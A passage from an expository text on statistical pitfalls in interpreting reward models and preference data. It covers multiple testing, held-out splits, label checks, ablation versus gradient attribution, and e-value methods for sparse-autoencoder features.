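SAE training is often the least serious of these. If annotators supplied the labels and SAE training used only the text, it cannot have fitted the features to the labels. Reward model scores are riskier because the hidden states the SAE is trained on contain much of the information in the score.

Training the SAE on separate text avoids the problem. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained their SAE on chat logs and web pages before applying it to a preference dataset.

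### What splitting costs

Suppose a feature's true correlation with the score equals five standard errors when estimated on all the data, so its expected $z$ is 5. It has a 0.63 probability of passing the Bonferroni threshold of 4.67 for 16,384 features.

If half the data picks the top 100 features and the other half tests them, the expected $z$ in each half is $5/\sqrt{2}$, or 3.54. When nearly all the other features are unrelated to the score, the cut-off for the top 100 is about 2.74, and the Bonferroni threshold for 100 tests is 3.48. The probability of passing both is

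$$\Phi(3.54 - 2.74) \times \Phi(3.54 - 3.48) \approx 0.79 \times 0.52 \approx 0.41$$

Shortening the list to 30 features raises this only to about 0.43. A one-sided test helps a little more, giving 0.47 for a list of 100. The screen has already suggested whether each feature goes with higher or lower scores, so the test on the second half needs to cover only that direction. None of these options reaches 0.63.

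A smaller dictionary also requires less correction for multiple testing. With 32 features, the threshold on all the data is about 3.2, and the same feature would pass 97% of the time. But a dictionary of 32 features may be too coarse to include the one that matters.

### When splitting is still better

A Bonferroni correction requires the researcher to count every test and compute a valid p-value for each, which often isn't possible. Someone who reads examples, drops a layer that looks odd and tries another pooling rule has made choices that the correction doesn't account for. A test on held-out data is still valid after all these choices, provided the researcher made every one of them before looking at the held-out results.

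Splitting the data also makes compute-heavy tests practical. With a Bonferroni correction, a list of 100 features needs only about 2,000 shuffles, compared with more than 327,000 for the whole dictionary. Testing a feature's label requires a language model to read every response. With 1,000 responses, that takes 100,000 readings for the 100 listed features and 16 million for the whole dictionary.

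Estimates from the second half are right on average only if the researcher reports all 100 of them. If the researcher reports only the features that pass the held-out test, the winner's curse returns. The reported effect of the feature above would then be about 22% too high on average.

Collecting more data recovers most of the power lost by splitting. If the researcher screens on all the original responses and tests on an equal number of new ones, the feature passes both stages with probability 0.92. A single Bonferroni test on the doubled data would raise that to 0.99, but few researchers would give up the protection of a separate test for that gain. New data are easy to get for a reward model but much harder for a study of human preferences.

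### Hypotheses in words

Readers of a paper see a feature's label rather than the feature itself, so it makes sense to test the labels. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method that looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. It trains an SAE on text embeddings and uses the lasso to select features that predict the outcome. A language model then labels each selected feature, and the label becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks.

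The method produced 60 hypotheses for three datasets of headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Of these, 45 were significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three competing methods. The other 15 may have come from false features, but a hypothesis can also fail because its label describes the feature badly or because another hypothesis in the same regression captures the same effect.

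Movva and colleagues prove how good a label has to be for the feature's association to carry over to it. Let $Z$ be 1 if the feature fires and $\hat Z$ be 1 if the label applies to the text. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let $S$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the property. Then

$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min(P(\hat Z = 0),\, P(Z = 0))}$$

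Precision is how often the feature fires when the label applies, and recall is how often the label applies when the feature fires.

Suppose responses with the feature win 20 percentage points more often, and the feature and the label each apply to 10% of responses. If precision and recall are both 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.11, so responses that fit the label must win at least 9 points more often. If both are 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.22, which is larger than the 20-point effect, so the inequality no longer guarantees any association.

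### 192 features in six preference datasets

*What's In My Human Feedback?* applies a similar method to preference data. Movva and colleagues trained a separate SAE with 32 features for each of seven datasets. Its input was the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in a pair. They did not screen the features for association with preference. Instead, they kept every feature whose label passed a check on held-out pairs, then tested each one in a regression that controlled for the difference in length. They applied a Bonferroni correction within each dataset. The counts for six of the datasets are:

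| Dataset | Labels that passed, out of 32 | Features that predict preference |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 22 | 7 |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 |
| Reddit | 25 | 12 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 |
| Total | 141 | 83 |

73% of the features passed the label check, and 59% of those predicted preference. The preference test is valid without held-out preferences because neither the SAE nor the label check used the annotators' choices, and the correction covers every feature tested. Across the six datasets, chance should account for at most 0.3 of the 83 hits on average.

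The share of features that pass in each dataset depends on the dataset's size as well as its annotators. Community Alignment, where 29 of 31 features passed, is also the largest dataset.

The label check is easier to pass than it sounds. A language model wrote five candidate labels for each feature, and another model read 300 held-out pairs and marked which response in each pair better fitted each candidate. Movva and colleagues kept the label whose marks correlated best with the feature, then used that same correlation to test the label. If all 32 labels in a dataset were worthless, picking the best of five would raise the chance that at least one passes from 5% to as much as 12%. Testing each chosen label on another 300 pairs would fix this.

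A more important weakness is that a label can pass with a correlation of only about 0.18, which explains 3% of the variance in the feature. The average correlation across all features was 0.33, or 11% of the variance. The 300 pairs also include only cases where the feature is active, so the check cannot detect when a label also fits many pairs where the feature is inactive.

### Flaws that held-out data share

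One of the most predictive HypotheSAEs hypotheses for congressional speeches was that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" marks a Republican speaker. Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, argue that this hit reflects the makeup of the dataset. The phrase is used mainly by the majority party, which manages the chamber's business, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. The association disappeared when they controlled for the session, and it reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority.

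A random split can't detect this, because 95% of the held-out speeches will also come from Republican-majority sessions. The marginal association is real in these speeches, even though the hypothesis is wrong about how Republicans talk. Holding out whole sessions could have exposed the error if some of them had a Democratic majority.

Preference data have similar problems. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. The dataset's creators had asked one language model to write four responses with diverse values to every prompt, so someone who wanted ideas for a formal outfit might get a lecture on renting clothes to reduce waste. The losses were not due to annotators disliking the environment, since Movva and colleagues note that 75% of them identified as centrist or left-leaning. New pairs from this dataset would confirm the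 effect, but it might vanish or reverse for people who had asked about sustainability.

Sengupta and colleagues built ExperiGen to catch such cases. One language model proposes a hypothesis, another tests it and suggests possible confounds, and the first revises it. They report that human reviewers rejected fewer than 5% of the accepted hypotheses, compared with 20–25% for earlier methods. They call this share the false discovery rate, but it is a useful measure of quality rather than the statistical FDR.

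ExperiGen also creates its own multiple testing problem, because its Bonferroni correction covers the revisions of each starting hypothesis but not the number of starting hypotheses. If 50 starting hypotheses were all worthless, up to 2.5 of them would pass on average. A separate held-out test is therefore still necessary. When Sengupta and colleagues compare methods, they count a hypothesis as valid only if it is significant on held-out data after a Bonferroni correction.

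### Agreement between two halves

Bhalla and colleagues use a weaker check. They wanted to predict what a chatbot would learn from Dolci, a public preference dataset, before training on it. They grouped SAE features that tend to fire together, and separately grouped preference pairs whose responses cover similar concepts. For each combination of a feature group and a group $B$ of pairs, they computed

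$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B}[u_i]$$

where $u_i$ is positive if the features are more common in the chosen response of pair $i$ and negative if they are more common in the rejected one. They ranked the combinations by the size of $\Delta$ and kept those for which $\Delta$ had the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

If a combination is unrelated to preference, its sign in each half is a coin toss, so it passes half the time. But the researcher looks only at combinations with a large $\Delta$, and these pass much more often. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the standardised effects in two equal halves. The effect in all the data is $Z = (Z_1 + Z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and $D = (Z_1 - Z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ measures the disagreement. The product of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ is

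$$Z_1 Z_2 = \frac{Z^2 - D^2}{2}$$

so the signs agree exactly when $D$ is smaller than $Z$ in absolute value. For an unrelated combination, $D$ follows a standard bell curve and is independent of $Z$. Therefore

$$P(\text{same sign} \mid Z = z) = P(|D| < |z|) = 1 - p$$

where $p$ is the ordinary two-sided p-value on all the data. A chance result with a p-value of 0.01 has a 99% probability of passing. If a researcher ranks 10,000 unrelated combinations, all measured with equal precision, and takes the top 100, about 99.5 of them will pass the sign check on average. It makes no difference whether the ranking or the check comes first.

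Ranking by the raw size of $\Delta$ makes the problem worse, because estimates from small groups are noisier and so more likely to be large by chance.

The check does have some uses. It rarely rejects a strong real effect, since one with an expected $z$ of 5 passes more than 99.9% of the time. If a single bizarre response produces the whole effect, the half without that response gives no support, and the combination fails about half the time. The check is more informative when the halves come from different sources, such as coding questions and personal advice, because an artefact of one source may not exist in the other.

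To confirm the hits properly, the researcher would rank combinations on one half of the data and test the top ones on the other. Requiring the same sign in more parts of the data also reduces false discoveries, but slowly. With ten equal parts, an unrelated feature has the same sign in all of them with probability 1/512, so about 32 features in a dictionary of 16,384 would still pass by chance.

Bhalla and colleagues have better evidence than the sign check. They trained a model on Dolci with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and compared its responses before and after training. The predicted changes explained 90% of the variance in the actual changes across feature groups. In a second analysis, which predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, the predictions explained 58%.

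The prompts came from Dolci, but the responses were new. This is strong evidence that the ranking is informative overall. It doesn't measure how many of the listed combinations are false, because a few large and obvious changes, such as more formatting, can account for most of the variance.

### Using one held-out set many times

A held-out set gives valid p-values only while its results don't influence what the researcher tests. Suppose someone tests 100 features with a Bonferroni correction, finds nothing, changes the pooling rule and tries a new list on the same held-out data. If every feature is unrelated to the score and the rounds are independent, the probability of at least one false confirmation after 20 such rounds is about 64%. Dividing the threshold by 20 would fix this, but only if the researcher has kept track of the number of rounds.

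Smaller uses of the held-out data can bias results just as much. Suppose a screen selects 100 independent features that are unrelated to the score, and a researcher keeps those whose correlation with the score has the same sign in 1,000 held-out responses as in the screen. About 50 will remain. If the researcher flips the negatively correlated ones and averages them all, the average will correlate with the score at about 0.18 in the held-out data. That is about 5.6 standard errors above zero, though the true correlation is zero. The selection fits noise in the held-out data even though it uses only one bit of information per feature.

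The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, limits how much the researcher can learn from the held-out set. A program holds the data and answers one query at a time, such as "what is this feature's correlation with the score?":

1. It computes the answer on both the screening data and the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the screening answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set.
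3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added, and charges the query to a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The researcher can then ask an enormous number of questions, even when each depends on earlier answers, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. However, the answers are less precise. With a threshold of four standard errors, a check on 1,000 held-out responses would miss errors of up to about 0.13 in a correlation. It would catch a badly overfitted combination of features, but it couldn't confirm a single feature with a correlation of 0.1. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 takes about 16,000 responses.

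The reusable holdout makes more sense for human preference labels than for reward model scores, because the researcher can usually score new responses with the reward model for each round.

### New prompts, dictionaries and reward models

New prompts from the same dataset support a claim about that dataset. Wider claims need other kinds of replication, and a real hit can fail some of them:

| What the researcher changes | Claim that agreement supports | Why a real hit might fail |
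|---|---|---|
| Prompt source | The association is not specific to one dataset | The feature matters only for some topics |
| SAE seed or dictionary | The concept does not depend on one SAE | The new SAE splits or merges the feature |
| Reward model | Reward models in general share the preference | The first model has an unusual bias |

If a claim is about one reward model, a failure in another doesn't refute it, because reward models differ. For a claim about reward models in general, the sample size is the number of models, however many prompts the researcher uses. Five models would all agree in sign by chance one time in 16. That figure assumes the models are independent, and models that share a base model or preference data are not.

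It is hard to decide which features correspond across two dictionaries. Movva and colleagues trained two SAEs on HH-RLHF with different random seeds and matched each feature to the one with the most similar label. They also repeated the analysis with a different embedding model. They conclude that the features are reproducible, and many of the matches they print are close. But this method finds a match for every feature, and some of the matches are loose. For example, it paired a label about not giving instructions for a harmful or rude action with one about brief answers that lack detail. Those two features could easily have different effects on preference.

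It would be more convincing to match features by how strongly their activations correlate on a shared set of texts, then check on other texts whether the matched features are similarly associated with the score. A comparison with randomly paired features would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

### Testing the label separately

Three relationships are involved in a claim such as "the reward model favours apologies": the label should describe the feature, the feature should track the score, and apologies themselves should track the score. Testing the first two doesn't establish the third. If the label correlates with the feature at $a$ and the feature correlates with the score at $b$, the correlation between the label and the score can be anywhere in the range

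$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

The range excludes zero only if $a^2 + b^2 > 1$. With the average label accuracy of 0.33 in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, the label is guaranteed to be associated with the outcome in the same direction as the feature only if the feature's correlation with the outcome is more than 0.94. Even with an excellent label ($a = 0.9$), the feature would need a correlation of 0.44, which few features have.

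The direct test of a label is to apply it to new responses, without looking at the feature, and see whether it predicts the score. Movva and colleagues ran this kind of test on human preferences with 12 general labels. A language model read 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets and marked which response fitted each label better. Direct, concrete answers and structured formatting were preferred across datasets, but other effects changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena and less likely to win in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena and was the most disliked property in PRISM. A label that predicts preferences correctly in one dataset can therefore predict them wrongly in another, even when the measurement is accurate in both.

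Some annotators in Community Alignment also explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of them mentioned at least one of the four features active in the response pair, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. Without this baseline, the 60.4% would look like much stronger evidence than it is.

Automatic scores for labels are less reliable than they appear when reported as a single number. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the labels of about 250 SAE features in each of two language models, then repeated the process with a new random draw of example texts from the same source. They used four common scoring methods. For three of them, the ten features with the highest-scoring labels in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as, or less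 than, two random lists would.

The average scores were stable, which hid the changes in ranking. Across four text sources, for example, the average of one score in the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 while individual features moved up and down the ranking. The low agreement between rankings could partly mean that the features are about equally easy to label, in which case no ranking would be stable. Either way, a researcher who illustrates a paper with the features that have the highest label scores is choosing them largely at random. Scoring each label on several separate draws would show which differences are real.

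### Replication rates in brain imaging

There is no comparable replication rate for reward features, but there is one for brain imaging. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes a claim about brain scans and fixes the analysis before computing results. The claim must then pass five checks: correction for multiple tests, measured confounds, statistical power, stability under other reasonable analyses, and replication in independent data.

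Of 289 claims, 74 passed every check. Wei and colleagues retested 65 of these on participants they had set aside, along with 144 of the claims that had failed:

| Result on the new participants | Passed all checks at first | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Replicated | 41 of 65 (63%) | 22 of 144 (15%) |
| Passed all five checks again | 16 of 65 (25%) | 5 of 144 (3%) |

The checks were informative, but more than a third of the claims that had already replicated once failed to replicate again. The claims that failed are not necessarily false. If a real effect had an 80% chance of replicating and a nonexistent one had a 2.5% chance, a 63% replication rate would mean that about 78% of the claims were real. Low power also explains much of the gap between 63% and 25%, since 22 of the 65 claims failed only the power check. Low power would be harder to excuse in a study of reward models.

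Revised claims did worse. When a claim failed, a language model could propose and test new versions, with a correction for every version tried. Of the revisions that passed all five checks and were then tested on the new participants, 17% passed again when the model had been told which checks the original failed, and 7% when it had been told only that the original failed.

Wei and colleagues also measured how well replication alone protects against confounding. They built 150 deliberately flawed claims, including 42 in which the groups being compared came mostly from different scanning sites. A rule that accepted any claim with p < 0.05 and the right direction in every dataset accepted 28% of the flawed claims, and 98% of those had the site confound. These claims replicated because the difference between scanners was also present in the replication data.

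## Testing hits by changing the model's activations

New prompts can share a confound with the old ones, just as the new brain scans did. If long answers score well and a feature fires more in long answers, the association will replicate whether or not the feature affects the score. But a researcher can change the feature's activation inside the reward model and recompute the score on the same text. Because the answer's length hasn't changed, it can't explain a difference in the score. This tests the causal null, that a specified change to the activation leaves the average score unchanged.

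### Ablation, steering and gradients

To ablate feature $j$ of an SAE, the researcher subtracts its activation times its direction, $z_j d_j$, from the hidden state at every token and runs the remaining layers as usual. The part of the hidden state that the SAE fails to reconstruct is unchanged. To steer with the feature, the researcher adds a chosen multiple of $d_j$ instead.

Ablation can set an activation to zero, but *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists other common choices: the average activation over a dataset, the activation from a different input, or the original activation plus random noise. Zero is a natural value for an SAE feature, which is off in most responses, but text may never produce it in a neuron whose activation is always near 5. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which ablates neurons inside reward models, average values gave more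 variable results than zeros, even though averages seem safer.

Gradients make it possible to predict the effect of an edit without running it. The gradient of the score gives the change in score per small change in each coordinate of the hidden states. Suppose a feature has an activation of 0.4 at one token, and the score rises by 2 points per unit along the feature's direction. The gradient then predicts that ablation will lower the score by 0.8 points. In general, for hidden states $H$, an output $F(H)$ and an edit $\Delta(H)$, the predicted average effect is

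$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

Guo and colleagues call this the intervention attribution. One backward pass per response, the same computation used in training, gives the prediction for every feature at once. For 1,000 responses and 16,384 features, this takes 1,000 backward passes instead of up to 16 million separate ablations.

### Why a real correlation can fail to predict the effect

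Suppose two features always have the same activation, and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first feature gives a slope of 1, but editing the first feature alone doesn't change the output. More data wouldn't help, because the two features never differ in natural text.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $V$ be the set of directions in which the hidden states vary across natural prompts. Take any direction $\zeta$ at right angles to all of $V$, any observed hidden state $x_1$, and define a second function

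$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_1)$$

On every natural prompt, $F_\zeta$ and $F$ give the same output, so every correlation, rank test and probe coefficient is the same for both. But if the average edit is $\bar u$, the effects of the edit under the two functions differ by $\bar u^\top \zeta$. Unless $\bar u$ lies in $V$, this difference can be any number, depending on $\zeta$, so a table of activations and outputs cannot determine the size of the effect or even its sign.

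The result limits what anyone can learn from the table alone. A researcher who has the weights can still learn the model's own response by computing the gradient. The result applies only to edits that leave $V$. In the experiments, Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups of at most 11, so the observed differences in each group spanned at most 10 directions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside them. With enough varied prompts, $V$ might include every direction. The proof would then no longer apply, but the regression could still give the wrong answer.

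Their second theorem shows where such errors come from. Fit a straight line that predicts the output from the feature's strength at the last token, and multiply its slope by the average size of the edit. This gives the probe-implied change $\rho(\Delta)$. Its gap from the gradient prediction is exactly

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e$$

The Stein residual, $s$, arises when the output depends nonlinearly on the feature. The regression measures the slope between responses, while the gradient measures the slope at each response. Suppose a citation feature's activation is always 0 or 1, and later layers add 2 points to the reward whenever it exceeds 0.5. The regression slope is 2, but the gradient is zero at every response because a tiny change from 0 or 1 never crosses 0.5. Ablating the feature where it is active lowers the reward by 2 points, as the regression predicts and the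 gradient does not. A gap between $\rho$ and $\alpha$ therefore isn't always due to an error in the probe.

The omitted-variable term, $c$, covers the example of two identical features, where the regression coefficient for one feature includes the effect of everything correlated with it. It also covers edits at tokens that the probe doesn't use. If a feature never fires at the last token, a last-token probe predicts that ablating it does nothing, however much it matters earlier in the text.

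The edit–gradient covariance, $e$, matters most for rare features. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of responses, with an activation of 5. On those responses it lowers the score by 1 point per unit of activation, and on the rest, changing it has no effect on the score. Ablating the feature raises the average score by 0.05 points. Multiplying the average edit of −0.05 by the average gradient of −0.01 gives 0.0005, a hundredth of the real effect.

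### Gradients and probes on four models

Guo and colleagues tested this on four language models, each with an SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic, and the output was the log-probability of the right answer. They selected features using 7,063 prompts, first applying an importance method that allows for dependence between features and then the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They used 1,755 other prompts to measure the features' effects.

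| Model | Median size of gradient attribution, relative to probe coefficient | Gradient predicts the sign of an ablation | Probe predicts the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The ablation columns cover only ablations that changed the output. The Llama row rests on just 23 pairs of a feature and a task.

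The probes got the sign right only 17–35% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin toss, partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. For GPT-2 and the Gemma models, roughly a third of the selected pairs had a probe-implied change near zero but a larger gradient effect, nearly always because the feature never fires at the last token. If a third of predictions were zero and the rest were coin tosses, the probe would be right about 33% of the time. The figures for these three models are lower than that, but the count of zeros leaves out features whose gradient effect was also tiny. The probe's sign seems to carry little information about the effect of ablation, but these results don't show that researchers should reverse it.

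The gradient is almost guaranteed to be accurate for small steering steps, since a gradient is the limit of small steps. Its accuracy on full ablations is more impressive. It was also fairly accurate for steering steps as large as the feature's highest observed activation, but at five times that size it was off by more than half for most pairs.

The difference affects which features a researcher would pick. In 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, the feature with the largest gradient attribution also had the largest steering effect. The top feature by the importance method had the largest steering effect in 3 combinations, and the top feature by probe coefficient did in 1.

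Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B gives the completion "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changes that probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403. They note that they chose this example after seeing the results, using a rule that required a contrast favouring the gradient, so the table is much better evidence.

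None of these outputs is a reward score. The nearest evidence from reward models comes from Nadaf, who compared each sublayer's direct contribution to the score gap with the effect of swapping its activation between the two responses. Over about 695 pairs per model, the average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, so the direct contributions were no guide to the effects of the swaps. This doesn't contradict the good results for gradients, because gradients include what later layers do with a sublayer's output, which direct contributions ignore.

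### When ablation supports 45% of enriched features

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measures how often a feature that passes a correlational screen also passes an ablation test. It trains TopK SAEs on two layers of each of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. It uses separate parts of the data for training the SAEs, labelling the features and ablating them.

Each feature's label is the next token most over-represented where the feature fires. A feature passes the screen if that token is more than four times as common there as elsewhere in the data. All 16 null features tested failed this screen. There were four for each layer: a random direction, a feature with scrambled coordinates, a noisy copy of a real feature, and a feature that almost never fires.

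None of the 16 nulls passed, but this is limited reassurance. Even if they were random draws from one population of nulls, zero passes would be compatible with a pass rate of up to 17%. Each null also had only one chance to pass, whereas the experiment went on to test the 150 most enriched of the 6,144 or 8,192 features in each dictionary.

For the ablation test, let $\Delta L_C$ be the rise in the model's prediction error on the labelled token when the feature is ablated, and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ the rise everywhere else. The statistic is

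$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

and a feature counts as supported if $S > 1.96$ and $\Delta L_C > 0$. Of the 600 selected features, 191 had labels that were too rare in the test data and 4 had no suitable control. Ablation supported 45% of the other 405. The controls were features from the same layer with similar firing rates and strengths but different labels, tested on the selected feature's token, and ablation supported 0.5% of them. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 29 to 58 percentage points.

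Multiple testing explains little of the 45% pass rate. Roughly 182 of the 405 features passed. If all 405 were null, about 10 (2.5%) would exceed 1.96 by chance, and the controls suggest the number is closer to 2. So the screen finds features with specific effects far more often than picking active features at random would.

The other 55% aren't necessarily false, because the test may have missed their effects. The experiment measured the test's sensitivity by ablating directions built from gradients to affect the labelled token. In Pythia-410M, these ablations often had the wrong effect, so they couldn't validate the test. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the enriched features. If it were equally sensitive to ordinary features, about 44% of the enriched features would have a real effect. But directions built to have an effect are probably easier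 to detect, so the true share could well be higher.

The percentage of features supported also depends on the type of edit, as well as on the features themselves. Switching features on where they are normally inactive supported 65% of them, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. A feature counts as supported if its effect on one token is clearly larger than on the rest, so a supported feature may still have a tiny effect.

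### Value neurons

The best-known ablation result for "reward" features comes from a search by Xu and colleagues, who define the reward as whether the model's own answer to a question is correct. They trained a small network, the value probe, to predict this reward from one layer's hidden state. Training moves the prediction at each token towards the prediction at the next token, and the prediction at the last token towards the actual reward. They then summed the absolute weights connecting each neuron to the probe's first hidden layer and called the 1% of neurons with the largest sums "value neurons". In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they ablated, that is about 36 of 3,584 neurons.

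The unedited model solves 75.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. These are its accuracies after setting 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero:

| Neurons zeroed | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
| Random | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Chosen by a next-token probe | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Largest weights | 74.6% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
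| Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% |

With 500 problems, the standard error of each accuracy is about 2 points, so the small rise for random neurons in layer 2 is noise. The drop to 37.0% is about 13 standard errors. The next-token probe is a good control because it shows that choosing neurons by probe weights doesn't automatically select neurons that the model's accuracy depends on.

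A few coordinates in a language model's hidden state have enormous activations that the whole network depends on. Random neurons are a poor control for these, because a random 1% of neurons has only a 1% chance of including any particular one. Xu and colleagues therefore tried four methods from earlier work on unusual activations and weights. In layer 2, these methods left accuracy between 65.8% and 76.0%, far above 37.0%. Xu and colleagues still list overlap with large activations as a possible confound. It would help to know how many of the 36 value neurons have unusually large activations, and what happens when those are left unchanged.

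They also list stability, meaning whether a probe trained on new answers from the same model would choose the same neurons. They did compare the model with its base model, from before reinforcement learning. At the 1% level, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one set was 0.283, compared with 0.005 for random sets. That is far above chance, but only about 16 of the 36 neurons are the same.

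It is unclear whether these neurons have anything to do with reward. Zeroing them in layer 2 also cut accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on grade-school maths and from 82.2% to 66.2% on science questions. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy changed by only +3.6 and −3.0 points. Xu and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward.

Answer length could also explain this result, since maths solutions are longer than factual answers. Suppose the ablation does general damage that gives each token a 0.3% chance of making the answer fail. A 300-token solution would then fail 59% of the time and a 5-token answer only 1.5% of the time, even if the neurons had nothing to do with reward. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, a study of neurons and grammar, includes the kind of control that would help. It ablates enough other neurons to damage the model's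 text prediction equally, then checks whether grammar suffers as much.

The neurons may also track how hard a question looks. Before the model starts its answer, they predict success with an average AUC of 0.67 at the best of several pruning levels. Question length alone has an AUC of 0.62, and for one of the four models it predicts success better than the neurons do.

Xu and colleagues call the ablations "causal evidence" in the abstract but preliminary evidence in the section that describes them. "Preliminary" seems right. The model clearly relies on something in those neurons to solve maths problems, but it is still a guess that it relies on their information about reward. Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but don't give its results, which don't appear to be public.

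### Ablating thousands of features is also multiple testing

A reward model is deterministic, so an ablation's effect on one response can be measured exactly, but its average effect over prompts is uncertain. Suppose a typical ablation's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across responses, and the researcher ablates each of 16,384 features on 100 responses. The standard error of each average is then 0.05 points, so even if every true average were zero, the largest observed average would be about 0.2 points. Trying several layers, kinds of ablation or steering strengths creates more chances for false discoveries.

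Ranking features by gradient attribution is also a search, because one backward pass scores every feature in the dictionary. The researcher therefore needs new prompts to estimate the effects of the top-ranked features, just as after a search by correlation.

With ablations, unlike correlations, researchers are also tempted to stop early. Each ablation takes a forward pass, so they tend to run ablations in batches until the result looks clear. If a feature has no effect and the researcher tests all the results so far at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%.

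E-values deal with both problems. An e-value $E$ is a statistic that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are then unlikely under the null, since

$$P(E \ge 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

and an e-value of 20 is at least as convincing as a p-value of 0.05.

An easy way to build an e-value is to bet against the null hypothesis that ablating a feature is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The researcher starts with 1 dollar and, before each response, bets half of the money that the score will fall. A correct guess increases the money by half, and a wrong one halves it. Under the null, the expected amount stays at 1 dollar. If the score falls in nine responses out of ten, the researcher ends up with $1.5^9 \times 0.5$, or about 19 dollars, so the e-value is about 19.

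In a fair game, the chance of *ever* reaching $1/\alpha$ dollars is at most $\alpha$ (Ville's inequality). The researcher can therefore check the evidence after every response and stop whenever it is strong enough. This flexibility makes the test more conservative. The one-sided p-value for nine out of ten is 0.011, but an e-value of 19 corresponds to a weaker p-value of about 0.05.

For many features, Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas published a version of Benjamini–Hochberg called e-BH in 2022. Sort the $m$ e-values from largest to smallest, find the largest $k$ for which

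$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{m}{qk}$$

and keep the top $k$ features. This controls the FDR at $q$ however the features depend on one another, and the proof takes a few lines. If the procedure keeps $R$ features, each has an e-value of at least $m/(qR)$, so $1/R \le q e_j/m$ for each one. The false discovery proportion adds up $1/R$ over the null features kept, so it is at most $q/m$ times the sum of all the null e-values. That sum has an expected value of at most $m$, so the FDR is at most $q$.

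With 16,384 features and $q = 0.1$, a single hit needs an e-value of 163,840, and each hit in a list of 100 needs 1,638. These e-values are reachable because money grows exponentially when the bets are good. If ablating a feature lowers the score in 70% of responses, a researcher who makes the best bets reaches 163,840 after about 146 responses and 1,638 after about 90.

### Two applications to language models

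*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) applies e-BH to ablations of SAE features. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Of 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small, the method kept six at an FDR of 5%, and five of those have published interpretations that fit the task. In ten simulation runs where the true effects were known, it made no false discoveries.

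Knockoffs with Gaussian decoys found none of the features on the same data, but this is limited evidence against them. At a 5% false discovery rate, the knockoff+ rule selects either no features or at least 20. If Khera used that version and only about six features matter, it was unlikely to find them. Knockoffs also test whether a feature adds information beyond the other features, which ablation does not test. The correction for 89 tests is enough only if the 89 candidates were chosen using different prompts from those in the tests.

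Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses the same betting idea to estimate effects. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with, say, 95% probability. To build it, place bets against every possible value $m$ of the average. After $n$ observations $B_t$ between 0 and 1, the money won against $m$ is

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_t (B_t - m)\big)$$

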